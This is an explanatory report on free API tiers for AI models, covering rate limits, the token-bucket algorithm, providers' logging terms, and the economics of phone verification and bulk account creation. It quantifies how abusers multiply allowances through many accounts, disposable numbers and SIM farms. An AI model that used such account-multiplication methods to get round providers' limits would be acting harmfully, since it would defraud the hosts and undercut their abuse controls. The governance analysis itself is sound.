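# Free API Access to Frontier AI Models: Rate Limits, Identity Checks and Governance

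## What is a free hosted API tier, and who offers one?

A free hosted API tier lets programs use an AI company's service without payment, within limits the company sets. "Hosted" means the company runs the model on its own computers, so the user needs no special hardware. An API (application programming interface) lets a program send requests to the model, in place of a person typing into a chat window. In late 2026, NVIDIA, Google, Groq, Cerebras, Cloudflare and OpenRouter all run free tiers for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

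Free chat services are better known than free API tiers, but an API lets a program send requests all night, compare the answers and pass them to other programs. Students use free tiers to learn, and developers use them to test products. Spammers can also use them, as can companies that want to copy a model by training their own on its answers. Providers respond by capping usage and checking users' identities, with requirements that range from an email address to a passport. It is an open question in AI governance whether these checks could also serve public policy, as banks' checks on their customers do.

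### From account to reply

A developer first creates an account and generates an API key, a secret string that ties each request to that account. The developer's program then sends the key with a model's name, the prompt and a cap on the length of the answer. A user-maintained guide on Mintlify, a documentation service, shows how to do this in about fifteen lines of Python. Its sample program sends a greeting to Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that NVIDIA hosts, and limits the reply to 1,024 tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, on average somewhat shorter than an English word.

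When a request arrives, the host (the company whose computers run the model) looks up the key and checks whether the account is within its rate limit, a cap on requests or tokens in a given period. If it is, the host runs the model. Running a trained model is called inference, and it is the expensive step because each answer occupies costly chips until it is finished. Groq, which designs its own inference chips, states in *Rate Limits* that the reply includes headers giving the remaining allowance. A program that exceeds the limit receives a 429 error instead of an answer. Groq adds that going over the limit on the free plan never results in a bill.

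The key is also linked to a record of the account's use. OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, lets a developer query a key to see this record. OpenRouter's *Limits* lists the fields returned, which include the account's usage for the day, week and month, and whether the user has ever paid. What else a host knows about a free user depends on what it asked for at sign-up.

Many hosts, including NVIDIA and OpenRouter, have copied the request format of OpenAI's API, so a developer can move a program from one free tier to another by changing the address, the key and the model's name. It is also technically possible for one person to hold keys at all of these hosts.

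### Three kinds of provider

Google is the clearest example of a developer serving its own models. Its Gemini models are closed, meaning that outsiders can use them only through services Google permits. The free tier requires an active project, which holds a user's keys and settings, but no billing account. Google does not publish figures for the free limits, but shows them to each user in AI Studio, its tool for developers. *Gemini API Pricing* (2026), an October guide from the software vendor Puter, lists only the Flash family, Google's smaller and cheaper line, in the free tier.

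A hosted model catalogue runs many models, often from several developers, behind one API. NVIDIA, Groq, Cerebras and Cloudflare all run one. Most of these models are open-weight, which means that anyone with the hardware can download the trained parameters and run the model, so the host usually needs only a suitable licence from the developer. Groq and Cerebras, both chip companies, give free users much the same choice: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and a mid-sized model from the Chinese Qwen family. Cerebras labels its offer a "Free Trial". Cloudflare, a network company, meters use in "Neurons", its own unit of computing work. CostBench's *Best LLM API with a Free Tier in 2026* (2026), a price comparison checked on 6 August, lists a free allowance of 10,000 Neurons a day and a price of $0.011 per 1,000 beyond that, which makes the daily allowance worth $0.11.

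An aggregator uses its own account system and passes requests on to several hosts. OpenRouter is the main example, and its *Nemotron Nano 9B V2 (free)* (2025) advertises one API for more than 400 models and providers. The names of OpenRouter's free variants end in ":free". The user signs up with one company, but another runs the model and may apply its own terms to the prompts.

One company can fill two of these roles. NVIDIA develops the Nemotron models, hosts them in its catalogue alongside other developers' models, and serves some of the Nemotron models to OpenRouter's users.

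The code-hosting company GitHub opened GitHub Models, a catalogue of AI models, in 2024 and closed it on 30 July 2026. GitHub (2026) announced the date on 1 July and planned short outages on 16 and 23 July as a warning. The closure applied to all customers, including those with programs still running on the service.

The table shows the free tiers as of late 2026, except for Cloudflare's row, which dates from August. Groq's entry on whether prompts are used for training is based on TokenPass' *Free Tiers* (2026), a comparison site's list from June.

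| Service | Models free by API | Limit | Sign-up | Are prompts kept or used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA API catalogue | Over 160 models, mostly open-weight | Unpublished and variable; staff and users refer to 40 requests a minute | Verified account; users report a phone check | Varies by model; NVIDIA logs use of at least one |
| Google Gemini API | Flash family, according to Puter | Unpublished; shown to each user | Active project; no billing account | Yes, to improve Google's products |
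| OpenRouter | Variants marked ":free" | 20 requests a minute; 50 a day, or 1,000 after buying $10 of credit | Account; no payment | Depends on the host behind the model |
| Groq | gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3.8 27B and others | For gpt-oss-120b: 30 requests a minute, 1,000 a day; 200,000 tokens a day | Account; no card | Not for training, according to TokenPass |
| Cerebras | gpt-oss-120b, Qwen 3.8 27B | 5 requests a minute; 1 million tokens a day | Account; card rule unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
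| Cloudflare Workers AI | Its catalogue, except GLM-5.2 | 10,000 Neurons a day | Account; card rule unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

OpenRouter keeps the higher daily limit for anyone who has ever bought $10 of credit, even after their balance falls. Groq says in *Is there a free tier and what are its limits?* that it doesn't require a card for its free tier.

### NVIDIA's catalogue

NVIDIA, which sells the chips that much of the AI industry runs on, also offers members of its developer programme free endpoints for more than 160 models, according to the programme's FAQ. An endpoint is the network address at which a model accepts requests. Members can also download the models packaged with the software to run them, called NIM (NVIDIA Inference Microservices), and use them for research and development on up to 16 of their own graphics processors (GPUs).

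Clicking to continue on NVIDIA's sign-in page enrols the user in the Developer Program and counts as consent to its terms of use. In September 2026 NVIDIA told newcomers on the catalogue's front page to "create and verify" an account before using the APIs, but didn't explain there what verification involves. The guide on Mintlify lists a phone number as a requirement, and users on NVIDIA's forum describe the same check.

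NVIDIA used to limit free use with credits but now uses rate limits. *NVIDIA's Free AI*, a post on the blog of the software directory Stork.AI, describes the old system, which gave users 1,000 credits at sign-up and up to 5,000 in total. In the NVIDIA forum thread *“Request More” (+4,000 credits) option*, a customer, b.rajin, asked where the button for extra credits had gone, and a staff member replied that rate limits had replaced credits. The limits vary by model, and NVIDIA does not publish them, though each user can see a maximum on the catalogue's site after logging in.

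The change from credits to a rate limit matters because a user who has spent their credits must ask for more or leave, while a rate limit renews every minute, so a patient user can go on indefinitely. *NVIDIA Build (NIM API) Free Tier Guide*, an entry in a Chinese database of free AI offers, now lists the allowance as unlimited apart from a cap of 40 requests a minute. Two developers who asked NVIDIA for more in the summer of 2026 also gave 40 as their limit, in *Request to increase NVIDIA NIM API rate limit* and *Request for NVIDIA NIM API Rate Limit Increase*. The number has some official standing, since a moderator refers to "the 40 rpm rate limit" in NVIDIA's *API Rate Limit Increase is NOT granted by requesting it here*. However, NVIDIA warns in its FAQ that the rate may vary with the model and the number of people using it at the time.

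Another user in b.rajin's thread asked how long the trial lasts. Staff replied that it has no time limit, that users can begin once they create an account and get a key, and that "trial" covers any prototyping, research, development, testing or learning. However, at sign-in every user accepts NVIDIA's Technology Access Terms, which allow the company to end a promotional offer at any time and to suspend anyone's access at its sole discretion.

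Free users may not run a product in production, which NVIDIA defines as any use beyond development, testing, research or evaluation, such as business transactions or serving real end-users. Production on the user's own hardware requires a licence for NVIDIA AI Enterprise, the company's paid software suite. NVIDIA's *General FAQ* says the price starts at $4,500 per GPU per year, or about $1 per GPU per hour in the cloud, regardless of GPU size. Users who want to try production first can get a free 90-day licence. Developers who would rather not manage machines can use one of NVIDIA's partners, such as Hugging Face, and pay by use.

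Whether use counts as a trial depends on its purpose, not its volume. A researcher can run at the rate limit all day and still be within the trial, while a hobbyist who uses the API to answer ten visitors on a small website is arguably outside it. Their requests may look identical, so the rule is hard to enforce from traffic alone.

### What happens to the prompts

NVIDIA's users disagree about whether the company logs what they send. In *Bot farms are ruining build.nvidia.com. Please save this platform*, a forum thread from spring 2026, one participant wished for a paid plan without logging, "unlike this existing NIM free API which is logged". A post on Stork.AI's blog claims that NVIDIA records all inputs and outputs on its free endpoints and trains its own models on them. Others on the forum have read the contract and concluded that NVIDIA keeps nothing.

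The NVIDIA API Trial Terms of Service still govern the hosted trial. NVIDIA (2026) applies them in an August 2026 catalogue entry for the model Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. In the forum post *Clarification On Trial API Use*, the user Madison89 goes through the clauses. As Madison89 reports them, section 2.2 lets NVIDIA use, store and modify prompts and outputs during a session to provide the service, and section 2.3 bars NVIDIA from storing or using them after the session, except in specific cases. Section 3.3 covers operational data such as session metrics and error logs. An NVIDIA staff member confirmed the outline and clarified the exception, saying that NVIDIA uses the content solely to provide the service unless it discloses otherwise for a specific API service.

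On OpenRouter's page for *Nemotron 3 Nano 30B A3B* (2025), in a copy from 27 November 2026, NVIDIA tells users of the free version that it logs their use for security and "to improve NVIDIA products and services". NVIDIA says it does not link the session data it keeps for improvement to the user's identity or to any persistent identifier. It also asks users not to upload confidential information or personal data, which suggests that the logs hold more than timings and error codes.

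Under its trial terms, NVIDIA by default does not use content after the session. It makes exceptions for individual models by giving notice, so users have to check the notice for the model they are using. NVIDIA does keep data from this endpoint, but the claim that it logs everything is too broad. The claim that it trains on the data is an interpretation of the word "improve" in the notice, which may well include training, although NVIDIA does not mention training there.

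The Technology Access Terms complicate this because they contain a wider permission, which lets NVIDIA use content to modify and improve its products. However, they also give precedence to any separate agreement for a particular product, and the API trial has one. The thread also closed without an answer to Madison89's narrower question about whether a cache or log might outlive the session.

Google states the exchange more directly, listing "content used to improve our products" as a feature of its free plan and the opposite as a feature of its paid one. Spur, a vendor of customer-service software, notes that human reviewers may be involved. Google tells users who want to keep their prompts out of product improvement to link a billing account and prepay. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, once a user activates a billing account, the company treats all their use of the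 API and AI Studio as paid for data purposes, even when a particular service is free.

If TokenPass is correct, Groq requires neither a payment card nor data for training. On OpenRouter, the host behind each model sets the rules, so two free models on the same account can have different ones.

### Which models a free user can reach

The free catalogues include many open-weight models, some of them large and recent. The two developers who asked NVIDIA for higher limits in the summer of 2026 were using DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Nemotron, Kimi and GLM without paying. DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM come from Chinese companies. This list of models is based on users' accounts of what worked for them at the time, and NVIDIA changes its selection. Other hosts are more restrictive. Cloudflare reserves GLM-5.2 for its paid plan, the only model CostBench found restricted in this way.

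None of the strongest closed models appears to be free by API. Google says that users need a paid tier for its advanced models. According to Spur's guide, Gemini 3 Pro had no free API quota, although anyone could try it for free in AI Studio's chat window. This difference between free chat and free API access is common across the industry and easy to miss in lists of "free" models. OpenRouter's help page lists Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4 as examples of paid models.

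The evidence for a free tier on OpenAI's own API is thinner. ScriptByAI (2025), a third-party guide, marked GPT-5.2 and even the compact GPT-5 Mini as "not supported" on the free tier. The table of current limits in OpenAI's *Rate limits* starts with a tier called "Build". Neither source indicates a free allowance for the flagship model, though a lesser model might still have one. GitHub Models used to let developers call OpenAI's GPT-4o for free, alongside open-weight models, but that access is no longer available.

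Google's Flash models are therefore the best closed models available for free by API. The free catalogues also include OpenAI's gpt-oss, but it is an open-weight model. Other providers' free tiers mainly offer open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones.

### Why companies give inference away

The companies mostly describe free tiers as an entry point for developers who will later pay. Google invites developers to start free of charge and then "scale up" with prepaid and metered plans. OpenRouter describes its free quota on its help page as a taste of what is possible. When Cerebras introduced metered pricing in October 2025, it advertised paid limits more than ten times the free ones for as little as $10 (Cerebras, 2025). Groq shows free users what their requests would have cost on the paid plan.

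On its page about getting started with AI Enterprise, NVIDIA describes its free APIs as a place to "explore, prototype, and test". Its documents also show how free use can lead to a sale. When users complain of slow replies at busy hours, the company recommends that they run the model on their own machines or pay a partner. The downloadable packages run on NVIDIA's hardware, and using them in production requires the AI Enterprise licence.

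Observers also conclude that the catalogue exists to sell chips. The post on Stork.AI's blog argues that free access draws developers into NVIDIA's software and makes it hard for them to leave. A participant in the thread about bot farms suggested instead that NVIDIA cannot charge for inference because it would then compete with the data centres that buy its hardware. NVIDIA has confirmed neither theory. The blog's theory fits the published facts reasonably well, since a developer who builds on NIM and then moves to their own machines needs NVIDIA's GPUs. It is weaker on the OpenAI-compatible format, which lets that same developer move the program elsewhere in minutes. The forum user's theory is a guess, though it would explain why NVIDIA sends paying customers to its partners.

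Google says it benefits from the data, as does NVIDIA for the endpoint with the logging notice. Neither company has put a value on that data, and how much it influences their decision to offer free access is unknown. If Groq doesn't collect training data from its free tier, that suggests attracting customers can be enough reason to offer one.

Whatever a provider's motive, a free tier has to stay cheap to run, and coding agents have made that harder. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly as it works through a task, so one user can consume more in an afternoon than many people typing prompts. The software developer Simon Willison, who learned of GitHub's closure when an automated job failed, bet in *9th August 2026* (Willison, 2026) that agents had made free and subsidised tokens too expensive, though he noted that GitHub had given no reason. GitHub's handling of Copilot, its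 coding assistant, offers some support for this. When the company withdrew Copilot's free fallback models, it said that "Agentic usage is becoming the default" and required much more computing power, according to heise online's *GitHub removes free models from Copilot plans*. That explanation concerned a different product, but both products ran on the same kind of inference. Google had also cut its free API quotas in December 2025, and users complained loudly.

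## How do rate limits work, and how much use do they allow?

Google could make that cut overnight because the size of a free tier depends on a few numbers in the host's settings, usually requests per minute (RPM), requests per day (RPD) and tokens per minute (TPM). Google checks each limit separately, so with a limit of 20 RPM the twenty-first request in a minute fails, however short it is. In a similar example from OpenAI, 20 requests in a minute use up a 20 RPM limit even if each has only 100 tokens and most of a 150,000 TPM limit is unused.

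Hosts limit both requests and tokens because requests vary so much in size. In mid-2025 Google allowed free users of Gemini 2.5 Flash 10 requests and 250,000 input tokens a minute. A user could reach the token limit with one request containing a long novel, or the request limit with ten short ones. Hosts count tokens differently. Google's token limit covers only input. OpenAI counts either a request's estimated length or the cap the program has set on the answer, whichever is larger, so a program that sets a high cap uses up its allowance faster. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, counts only the output tokens its model actually writes.

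Spend-based limits cap how much money can be spent on an API in a given period. Google lets a project on its first paid tier spend up to $10 in any ten-minute window, and Anthropic limits an organisation on its "Start" tier to $500 a month. These limits mainly protect customers from surprise bills, and Google lists its limit as not applicable to the free tier. The nearest free equivalent is Cloudflare's daily allowance of Neurons.

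### The token bucket

When a request arrives, the host has to decide immediately whether the account is within its limit. Anthropic and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, both do this with the token bucket, an algorithm that network engineers developed to control data traffic. Each "token" is a permit to send something, and in AWS's version it covers one request.

Each account has a notional bucket that holds at most B permits, and the host adds new permits at a steady rate of r per second. When a request arrives, the host works out how many permits the account has:

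permits now = min(B, permits left last time + r × seconds since then)

If the account has at least one permit, the host removes one and runs the model. Otherwise, the host refuses the request.

Suppose a bucket holds ten permits and gains one every 1.5 seconds, for a limit of 40 RPM. A program starts with a full bucket and has 15 requests to send.

| Time | Permits available | Requests sent | Accepted | Refused | Permits left |
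|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 seconds | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 seconds | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 10 (full) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The program takes nine seconds and 23 attempts to get its 15 requests through. In any period of t seconds the account can send at most B + r × t requests, here 50 in the first minute after an idle period and 40 a minute after that. A smaller bucket forces more even spacing. Anthropic warns that it may enforce 60 RPM as one request per second, and OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* contains the same warning. NVIDIA has not published how it counts requests, so its 40 RPM limit may work differently from this example.

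Daily quotas often reset at a fixed time. Google resets its requests-per-day (RPD) count at midnight Pacific time, so a user limited to 20 requests a day can send 20 just before midnight and 20 more just after.

Servers refuse requests over the limit with a standard web code, 429 ("Too Many Requests"). *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defined this code and let servers add a Retry-After header that gives the number of seconds to wait. A well-written program waits at least that long. If there is no header, it waits one second, then two, then four between retries, and adds a small random delay so that many programs don't all retry at the same moment.

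AI companies now use the 429 code for more than sending requests too quickly. At OpenAI, it can mean that the customer has run out of prepaid credit or reached a spending limit, in which case retrying won't help. On OpenRouter, it can come from the model's provider when the provider is short of capacity. A user who reports "429 errors" may therefore not have exceeded their own rate limit.

### Whose requests count together?

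Nottingham and Fielding deliberately left each host to decide how to identify users and count requests. These choices determine how easily someone can multiply their allowance.

If a host counted use by API key, a user could double their limit in seconds by generating a second key. Google instead counts by project, so all the keys in a project share one limit, though under Google's wording a second project has its own. Anthropic counts by organisation, its term for a customer's whole account. OpenAI sets limits for both organisations and projects, and some of its models share a limit, so switching between them doesn't allow more use.

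Counting by account closes these gaps, but a user can still open a second account. A host can look for this by counting requests from each internet address. However, someone determined to get around the limit can route their traffic through many addresses. An address limit strict enough to stop them would also stop a classroom, because a university or an office may put hundreds of people behind one address.

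OpenRouter tells users that extra accounts or keys will not affect their limits because "we govern capacity globally". It does not explain how this works with its daily free quota, which depends on an account's credit purchases. If the claim means all free users draw on one pool, extra accounts can change who gets the capacity but can't increase the total.

### From 40 requests a minute to 20 a day

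Limits per minute and per day allow very different amounts of use. An account that sends 40 requests a minute without pause makes 40 × 60 × 24 = 57,600 requests a day. If each answer is 2,000 tokens long, the account receives 115.2 million output tokens a day. An account limited to 20 requests a day receives 40,000 tokens, which is 2,880 times fewer.

The table applies the same assumption to the free tiers described earlier, using the most recent limits reported by the hosts or their users. The last column shows how long an agent would need for a 50-call task if the limit were the only obstacle.

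| Free tier | Limit | Most requests a day | Output tokens a day | Task of 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 40 RPM | 57,600 | 115.2 million | 75 seconds |
| OpenRouter, after buying $10 of credit | 20 RPM, 1,000 RPD | 1,000 | 2 million | 2.5 minutes |
| Cerebras | 5 RPM, 1 million tokens a day | 500 | 1 million | 10 minutes |
| Google, Flash-Lite | 500 RPD | 500 | 1 million | Same day |
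| Groq, gpt-oss-120b | 30 RPM, 1,000 RPD, 200,000 tokens a day | 100 | 200,000 | 100 seconds |
| OpenRouter, no purchase | 20 RPM, 50 RPD | 50 | 100,000 | 2.5 minutes, then nothing until the next day |
| Google, Flash | 20 RPD | 20 | 40,000 | Third day |

Groq and Cerebras users reach the token cap long before the request limit. They will reach it even sooner if prompts count towards the cap, because an agent usually resends its task history with every call.

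The figure of 50 calls comes from NVIDIA's users. In *Request for NVIDIA NIM API Rate Limit Increase (40 → 200 RPM)*, a developer wrote that a single task "can easily generate 20-50 API calls" in a very short time. The post contains stray citation marks like those chatbots leave, so the number may not be a measurement. But other developers describe similar loads. In *Request to increase API rate limit from 40 to 200 RPM*, a user called Almas reported that one test run of a coding agent makes 50 to 80 calls within 30 seconds as the agent plans, reads files, writes code and corrects its errors.

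At 40 RPM, a task of 20 to 50 calls takes between 30 and 75 seconds, and Almas's 80 calls would take two minutes. These delays are a nuisance but don't make the work impossible. A more serious problem is that some agents stop when they receive a 429, and Almas reported that adding queues and delays did not prevent this. At 20 RPD, a 20-call task uses up the whole day's allowance, and a 50-call task finishes on the third day.

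### Why real use falls below the limit

Few users will reach the ceiling of 57,600 requests a day, partly because each answer takes time. If an answer takes 30 seconds and a program waits for it before sending the next request, the program makes two requests a minute. To make 40 a minute, it must keep 20 requests running at once (40 a minute × half a minute each). When a busy host queues requests, each answer takes longer and throughput falls, even though the limit has not changed.

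Hosts also reserve the right to provide less than their published limits. Google states that its limits "are not guaranteed", and Anthropic describes its own as maximums, with no guaranteed minimum. In the forum thread *Why do I only get 50 free requests per day*, a Gemini user reported in 2025 a quota of 50 requests a day for a model that Google's documentation listed at 100.

A sudden increase in use can also trigger a refusal. Anthropic compares an account's use in each minute with its recent peak and allows only a fixed step above it. OpenAI has a similar rule and advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Few free users operate at that scale, but OpenAI also counts failed requests towards the per-minute limit, which would affect small users as well. OpenRouter warns that failed attempts count towards its daily quota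 and that the companies behind popular free models often throttle them at peak times. Someone with 50 requests a day can therefore lose some of them to refusals they did not cause.

### Google's cut and NVIDIA's refusal

In mid-2025 Google still published its free limits, which included 250 requests a day for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 100 for the stronger 2.5 Pro and 1,000 for the smaller Flash-Lite. In December 2025 a user found that the Flash limit had fallen to 20 without warning, and started the forum thread *Do they really think we wouldn't notice a 92% free tier quota?*. In another thread, *Gemini - rate limit 20 RPD*, a user reported that the Flash-Lite limit had also fallen to 20.

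A Google staff member confirmed the reduction in both threads and said the company needed the computing power to meet demand for two other models, Gemini 3 Pro and the image generator Nano Banana Pro. The staff member wrote that the free tier was "highly unstable and not likely to persist" and that Google meant it for quick tests before a developer moves to the paid API. Some users suspected a bait and switch, and one guessed that Google had collected all the data it needed. The only evidence for either theory is the timing. One participant welcomed the change, hoping that fewer free users would mean steadier quality for paying ones.

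In Dharshini_R's *Clarification on Gemini API free-tier quota reduction and paid-tier stability*, a developer asked whether the cut was permanent. Google only referred them to its page on rate limits, which by July 2026 no longer listed free-tier limits for individual models.

The best evidence for the present limits is therefore a user's post from around September 2026, *Gemini 3.8 Flash Free Tier 20 RPD Is Too Limited*. It reports limits of 20 requests a day for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 500 for Flash-Lite. If those figures hold for other accounts, Google has left the Flash limit unchanged since the cut and restored about half of Flash-Lite's 2025 allowance.

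NVIDIA's users have the more generous limit, but they can't get it raised. The NVIDIA moderator who acknowledged the 40 RPM limit wrote in the same thread that there is no official way to get an increase on the free tier and that further requests might count as spam. The forum was receiving at least 10 to 20 automated requests a day, which the moderator blamed on AI agents and chat assistants that had found the first requests by web search. NVIDIA was discussing the limit internally but had apparently not changed it by August 2026, when sdnsale still reported 40 RPM and asked for 200 in *Request for NVIDIA Build API Rate Limit Increase*. Another user replied by quoting the moderator's refusal.

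Shortages of computing power affect free users elsewhere too. In November 2026, users of DeepSeek's free app and website complained of new daily quotas, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power*. After less than two hours of use, some had received a notice that the servers were busy. Paying subscribers can also face cuts. TechRadar's *‘It is unacceptable’* described a 40% drop in the quotas of Google's AI Ultra subscribers after 1 December 2026. Both cases concern consumer products, but free API users compete for the same kind of hardware.

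### Rationing and safety

OpenAI says its rate limits protect the API against abuse, share access fairly and keep the load on its servers manageable. Google and Anthropic give much the same reasons. OpenAI's example of abuse is an attacker who floods the API with requests to disrupt it, which is a threat to the service. A request for help with a crime is a threat to other people, and a rate limit treats it like any other request.

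The way companies adjust their limits also suggests that the limits mainly serve to ration computing capacity. Google cut its free quotas to free up chips for other models, and NVIDIA's limit varies with traffic. Neither company linked the level of its limit to what free users might do with the answers.

Rate limits can still reduce harm, because some kinds of misuse depend on volume. Suppose a spammer fits ten short emails into each 2,000-token answer. A limit of 20 requests a day allows 200 different emails a day, while a limit of 40 requests a minute allows 576,000. Copying a model from its answers also takes many requests. But a fraudster who needs one convincing letter, or someone looking for a single set of dangerous instructions, needs very few requests, and both limits allow that many. A low limit does slow down a person who tries many wordings to get past a model's refusals, even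 though the harmful answer they want may be short.

Some limits target bad actors more directly. Anthropic may start new organisations on a lower "Evaluation" tier and raises their limits as they build up a history, which it describes as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. Google's second paid tier requires $100 in payments and three days since the first payment, and its third requires $1,000 and 30 days. Someone who opens a new account after each ban has to start again on the lowest tier. On a free tier with one fixed limit, a new account allows as much use as an old one.

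This makes the number of accounts as important as the limit itself. The most that one person can extract is

total volume = accounts × limit × days

with the limit expressed per day. To make a million requests in 30 days at 250 a day, a person needs 134 accounts. At 20 a day they need 1,667. At NVIDIA's 40 a minute, one account running without pause is enough, and it finishes in about 17 days. The formula assumes that every account gets its full allowance. If a host also caps the total for all free users, as OpenRouter may do, that cap sets an upper bound however many accounts there are.

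A person's total use is the limit per account multiplied by the number of accounts, so they can offset any cut in the limit by opening more accounts. Google's reduction of its limit from 250 to 20 reduced the use available to a student with one account by 92%. Someone who creates accounts by script needs 12.5 times as many to keep the same total. That is easy unless each new account requires something that is hard to duplicate, such as a phone number.

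## What does phone verification prove, and how much does it deter?

Phone verification checks that a user can receive a code at a given telephone number. OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* explains that people can open an account and use ChatGPT without a phone number, but must verify one before they generate their first API key. The user selects a country and enters a number, then OpenAI sends a one-time code, by WhatsApp in some countries, for the user to enter on the website. Later keys on the same account don't need another check. The codes are short-lived, and Anthropic's *Verify your phone number* tells users to enter the newest one as soon as it arrives.

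### What the code establishes

A correct code shows that the person signing up could read a message sent to that number a few minutes earlier. It doesn't show their name, nationality or purpose, or whether they will still have the number tomorrow. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues) studied 300,000 phone-verified accounts that Google had disabled for abuse. People typically had access to the numbers behind these accounts for less than an hour, compared with a month for ordinary users.

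Some websites offer disposable phone numbers that anyone can use to receive a text. *Your Code is 0000* (2023), a study of these sites, found that people mostly use them to get around account checks, and that nearly 80% of the messages contained a one-time code. Messages linked to fake accounts had risen to millions a year, from thousands when last measured in 2018. Google, Facebook, banks and governments were sending codes to these numbers.

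Phone verification is weak evidence of who someone is. Its main effect is to make opening many accounts more expensive. A person can open one account with the phone they already own, but has to pay for more numbers to open a hundred.

### What a verification costs

In 2014, phone verification clearly raised the price of a fake account. Thomas and colleagues found email accounts on sale for $5 to $8 per thousand, while phone-verified Google accounts cost $85 to $500 per thousand. The price also depended on which numbers Google accepted. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014) reports that prices fell 30–40% while sellers were using free internet-telephony numbers. When Google restricted the carriers most often involved, prices returned to their earlier level.

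More recent prices come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks vendors that sell one-time use of a phone number to receive a code. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) presents a year of its data. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the researchers identified 17 vendors and chose a handful of the largest by web traffic that publish both prices and stock. A script collects these figures daily for each combination of country and platform, covering 546 platforms and 198 countries and regions. COTSI weights its average prices by stock, so an offer with 10,000 verifications for sale counts a hundred times as much as one with 100.

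The table gives averages for July 2024 to July 2025 from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Its two halves are separate lists.

| Country of the number | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X and Instagram | $0.10 |
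| Russia | $0.08 | Shopify | $0.08 |

When The Jerusalem Post reported on the study, a US number cost about $3 for WhatsApp but 8 cents for X. Roozenbeek suggested that messaging apps may vet sign-ups more strictly. Demand also affects prices. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts reveal the number's country, so anyone running a campaign abroad needs local numbers. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram.

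COTSI tracks OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, but the university's summary gives no average price for either, so a verified account at an AI company could cost much more or less than the US average of 26 cents.

These prices are for codes, which don't always produce a working account. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. If a buyer paid 26 cents for every attempt, a working account would cost $1.24 with the first vendor and 29 cents with the second. Dek attributes much of the difference to the type of number, because many platforms now block virtual numbers, while numbers on physical SIM cards look like any other customer's.

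Some buyers have purposes other than running networks of bots. SMSPVA, one of the vendors in the study, told The Jerusalem Post that it operates legally and serves testers, marketers and people who want to protect their personal data.

### Countries that register SIM cards

Some countries require people to show identification when they buy a SIM card. The carrier can then connect the number to a name, which police may be able to obtain, but the AI company still sees only the number. University of Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo-ID rules, and argue that regulating SIM cards could discourage online manipulation.

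However, a registration law doesn't guarantee a high price. Russia and Indonesia also require identification, yet their phone numbers were among the cheapest in the study. Enforcement and the price of the SIM card probably matter too.

A host that accepts numbers from many countries also gets little protection from the strictest countries' rules, because a buyer can choose a number from a country where they are cheap. When Russia banned the registration of accounts for third parties, vendors stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers in September 2025 but kept selling numbers from other countries. A host could refuse numbers from cheap countries, but that would turn away everyone who lives there.

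The supply of phone numbers is also large. In October 2025, European police seized equipment holding 40,000 active SIM cards, according to CyberScoop. The equipment supported a service that provided numbers to people in more than 80 countries. If each card could verify three accounts at one AI company, the seized cards could have verified 120,000 accounts there.

### Three accounts per number

A phone number can verify at most three OpenAI accounts over its lifetime, according to OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number*. Anthropic also allows three Claude accounts per number, although its support team can help a user unlink an old one.

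A cap matters because people who create accounts in bulk can spread the cost of a number. Suppose a number costs K and can verify m accounts, and each account also needs other things costing c, such as an email address. If the buyer uses every number fully, then:

cost per account = K ÷ m + c

*Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) applied this reasoning to the 2014 Google prices. A code for one account cost 14 cents. A SIM card cost up to 42 cents but could verify at least five accounts, and c was about half a cent. Sixty accounts cost $8.74 with separate codes and $5.38 with shared SIM cards. With a cap of three accounts per number, a 42-cent SIM card costs 14 cents per account, the same as a code, so sharing it saves nothing. Someone who wants only one account pays the same with or without the cap.

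Raising the price of codes has the opposite effect in this example. If the price rises by a cent, the person buying one code pays a cent more, while the bulk buyer keeps using SIM cards and pays nothing more.

The right cap depends on current prices. Maleki and colleagues repeated the calculation with COTSI's average US price of 26 cents per code and found that only a cap of one would remove the saving from buying a SIM card instead. With a cap of three, a 42-cent SIM card costs 14 cents per account, which is less than the price of a code. The SIM prices are more than a decade old, so this is a rough guide to whether the caps at OpenAI and Anthropic are tight enough.

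One company's cap doesn't stop the same phone number from being used at other companies. Dek notes that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, so vendors recover its cost from popular apps and treat sales for other platforms, which may include AI companies, as extra profit. Maleki and colleagues leave the sharing of numbers across companies to future work.

### The added cost of a request

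A verified account can send many requests before the host closes it, so the cost of the check is spread across all of them:

added cost per request = price of a verified account ÷ (daily limit × days before the account is closed)

At the US average price, phone verification costs 26 cents per account. A reasonable first guess for an account's lifetime is 30 days, since 68% of the accounts that Thomas and colleagues bought in their first round were disabled within a month. In 30 days, an account limited to 20 requests per day can make 600 requests, so the check adds 0.043 cents to each. An account running nonstop at 40 requests per minute makes 1,728,000 requests, so the check adds 0.000015 cents to each. The table gives the cost per million requests if the account lasts 30 days and if the host closes it after one day.

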